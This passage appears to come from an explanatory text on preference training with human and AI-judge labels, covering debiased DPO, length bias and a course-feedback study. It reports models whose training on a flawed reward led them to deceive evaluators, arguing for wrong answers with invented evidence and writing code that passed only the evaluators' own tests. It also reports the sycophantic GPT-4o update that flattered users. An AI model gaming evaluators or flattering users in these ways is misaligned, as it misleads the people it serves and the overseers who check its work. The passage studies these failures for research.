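Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. The evaluators had not become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

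Training changed the models' outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' methods. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, the trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

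As a control, the team trained models on the correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore responsible, not PPO itself.

The result closely resembles that of Zhou's maths experiment, with people in place of the LLM judge. But Wen's team didn't train a policy on an LLM judge's labels for comparison, so we can't tell from the study which kind of label does more damage. The people worked under strict time limits, and would probably have caught more mistakes with an hour for each program. Spot checks by a developer could also miss this problem, though they would catch the deception in Liu's experiments with reasoning judges.

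### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure affected ChatGPT users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains model updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The sycophantic GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, not the result of an experiment that isolated the cause. In its first statement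 on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users' ratings had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, much as GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the test scores for Zephyr.

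### Errors that people and judges share

Human labels can correct a judge only where people and the judge disagree. In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the simulated labellers did so in 64%, so replacing the simulated labels with human ones would have removed very little of the preference for length. People chose answers containing lists more often than the simulated labellers did (69% against 63%).

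Training on human labels and training on simulated labels also had similar effects on the policies. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683. When asked who made Berlin, the original model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The policy trained on human labels gave a short history in which Otto von Bismarck was the city's mayor. The policy trained on simulated labels invented a Roman city called "Berlinium".

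Other errors are more specific to LLM judges, such as some judges' preference for their own answers or those of related models. Human labels can correct these errors, although people also get tired and judge inconsistently.

Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of pairs, crowdworkers do so in 55%, and experts with plenty of time would do so in 50%. The crowdworkers' labels can correct 15 points of the judge's bias toward length, but the judge and the crowdworkers share the other five points of error. Detecting this shared error requires a better check than the crowdworkers' preferences, such as a hidden answer key or more careful evaluators.

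### Debiased DPO

Labelling everything by hand is expensive, so a developer may prefer to use people to measure the judge's errors. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed debiased DPO for this purpose. A judge labels a large dataset, and both people and the judge label a smaller one. Writing ℓ for the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, the new loss is

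loss = average of ℓ(judge's label) over the large dataset − average of w × [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)] over the small dataset

The second average estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, and subtracting it removes that distortion. The weight w adjusts for differences between the outputs in the two datasets.

For example, suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs that differ mainly in length. People label a random 500 of the pairs, so w is 1. They pick the longer answer in 275 (55%), while the judge picked it in 350 (70%) of the same 500. The estimated excess is 15 points, and subtracting it from the judge's overall 70% leaves 55%. In ordinary DPO on the judge's labels, the updates would balance at a reward margin of 0.85 in favour of longer answers. After the correction, they balance at 0.20, which reflects people's own preference for longer answers.

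The correction adjusts the loss and leaves the judge's individual labels unchanged. When the judge and a person agree on a pair, the two losses in the brackets are equal and cancel. When they disagree, the difference between the losses is the policy's reward margin in favour of the human choice, so each disagreement adds a constant push towards the output the person preferred.

This push doesn't weaken as the margin grows, unlike the push from an ordinary DPO pair. A large network that can memorise individual pairs could therefore keep lowering the loss by widening the margins on the disagreements. The theory avoids this by assuming that rewards are bounded and that the set of possible policies is not too complex.

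Xia and colleagues also assume that the policy can represent the reward behind people's preferences, that no relevant output has almost zero probability, and that the judge disagrees with people at some limited rate. Human labels count as the truth throughout. Under these assumptions, the loss in quality compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

(1/βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)]

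N is the number of judge-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, v measures the complexity of the set of policies, and ν is the rate of disagreement. The constant ε is the lower limit on the reference model's probabilities and on the weights. More judge labels reduce only the first term. The second term depends on the number of human labels, and fewer are needed when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

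This matters because judges disagree with people quite often. If they disagree on 125 of the 500 pairs in the example, the corrected figure of 55% has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 4.4 points, so the 10,000 judge labels add almost no precision. If they disagreed on only 75 pairs, all in the same direction, the margin of error would fall to 3.3 points.

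### How well the correction worked

To test the method, Xia's team had a judge label every pair and added trusted labels to a random 20% of them. They compared debiased DPO with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels and with DPO on trusted labels for all the pairs. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model for film reviews and against reference answers for the other tasks.

| Task | Trusted labels | Judge's labels | DPO on the mixture | Debiased DPO | DPO on trusted labels only |
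|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 40% flipped at random | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | people | 40% flipped at random | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | people | 40% flipped at random | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The judge's errors were random in the first three tests, although the method is meant for consistent errors. Only the last test used a real judge, and in that test a larger model took the place of people and also measured the final win rates. There, debiased DPO closed about 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and training on fully trusted labels, compared with 92% in the dialogue test with random errors.

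The comparison also lacks a baseline of DPO on the trusted 20% alone. A label that is flipped 40% of the time carries at most 4% as much information as a reliable one, so the 80% of pairs without trusted labels carried at most about as much information as reliable labels on 3% of the dataset, compared with 20% for the trusted subset. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from giving the trusted labels more influence, whether or not the judge's labels were useful.

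Results for a related online method, debiased IPO, support the same conclusion. On summaries with labels from two LLMs, ordinary IPO trained on the mixed labels had a win rate of 77.6%, and debiased IPO had 79.0%. Giving the trusted labels extra weight raised this to 82.4%, close to the 84.3% from training on the trusted labels alone.

### Which pairs should people label?

A developer can have people judge some qualities and an AI judge others. For Claude 2's preference model, people judged helpfulness and an AI judged harmlessness. Lee's experiments offer some support for this division, because AI labels were clearly better than human ones only on harmlessness.

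Within one subject, people can label the pairs that the judge is uncertain about, such as those where its verdict changes with the order of the answers, but this misses its errors on the pairs it is confident about. Suppose a judge is uncertain about 20% of pairs and gets 40% of those wrong, but only 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 16%. If people label all the uncertain pairs correctly, the error rate falls only by half, to 8%.

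Choosing only difficult pairs would also spoil the correction in debiased DPO, because the developer would measure a 40% error rate on those pairs and wrongly apply it to the whole dataset. A random sample avoids this. Alternatively, people could label every uncertain pair and a random tenth of the others, with each pair in that tenth counting ten times in the estimate. Xia's team leaves the active choice of pairs to future work.

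### Why a correction goes out of date

A correction reflects the judge's errors only on the outputs used to estimate it. In the length example, the judge's excess was 15 points on the original answers. Suppose online training doubles the length of the policy's answers, and people now prefer the longer of two new answers in only 35% of pairs, while the judge still prefers it in 70%. The excess is now 35 points, but the old correction subtracts only 15. The corrected rate is 55%, so training still favours longer answers even though people now prefer shorter ones.

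Offline DPO avoids this mistake because its pairs don't change, so a correct estimate for those pairs stays correct. But the policy can still move towards outputs that neither people nor the judge compared, and the correction isn't based on any data about them.

The weights can extend a correction from the human-labelled outputs to somewhat different judge-labelled ones. The weight w for each human-labelled pair is the product of two ratios, one for each output. Each ratio is the output's probability under the model that wrote the judge-labelled data divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled data. If both outputs are twice as likely under the first model, the pair gets a weight of four. Debiased DPO keeps these weights fixed during training, whereas debiased IPO recalculates them as the policy changes.

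Long outputs make the weights unstable. If two outputs have 100 tokens each and every token is 5% more likely under the first model, the pair's weight is about 17,000. A few pairs could then determine the whole correction. Debiased IPO limits the weights to a fixed range, which keeps training stable but leaves part of the judge's error uncorrected when the true weights are outside that range. No weighting can help with a kind of output that is missing from the human-labelled data. It is more reliable to have people label a fresh sample of the policy's outputs at intervals during training.

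### Teachers who label as they work

Fresh human labels are easier to get when people produce them during their normal work. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025), tried this in a probability course at a large university. As teaching assistants marked an assignment, they saw two suggested comments on each student's answer, one from GPT-4o and one from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They could pick a comment, edit it or write their own. After each assignment, the researchers trained the Llama model with DPO on these choices and used the new version for the next one.

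If an assistant picked a suggestion unchanged, that suggestion became the chosen output and the other became the rejected one. If the assistant edited a comment or wrote a new one, that text became the chosen output in two pairs, each with one of the suggestions as the rejected output. So the policy could learn from comments that were better than either suggestion, which is impossible when a labeller only picks between two outputs. Each assignment produced about 1,400 training examples on average.

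The researchers tested the model after several rounds with ten current and former members of the course staff. Each evaluator compared 60 pairs of comments on three problems, without knowing which model had written them. Some pairs compared the DPO model with GPT-4o, and others GPT-4o with the Llama model from before preference training. When comparing the DPO model with GPT-4o, the evaluators preferred the DPO model's comment in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2%, and found neither suitable in the remaining 3%. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o's. Those who preferred GPT-4o often found the DPO model's comments too wordy.

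Woodrow and colleagues used the system in two runs of the course, first with 330 students and 15 assistants, then with 289 students and 13 assistants. In every round analysed after preference training began, the assistants chose the DPO model's comments more often than GPT-4o's, by 1.5 to 13.7 percentage points. This excludes one round affected by a software fault. The problems changed each time and one assistant marked all the answers to each problem, so these figures aren't evidence of steady improvement from round to round.

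The assistants still wrote or edited between 49% and 71% of the comments. Yet when GPT-4o scored comments against a rubric, it gave the DPO model's comments a higher average (0.72 out of 1) than the teachers' (0.68). A developer who relied on that score might have concluded that the teachers were no longer needed. The study didn't measure whether either set of comments helped students learn.
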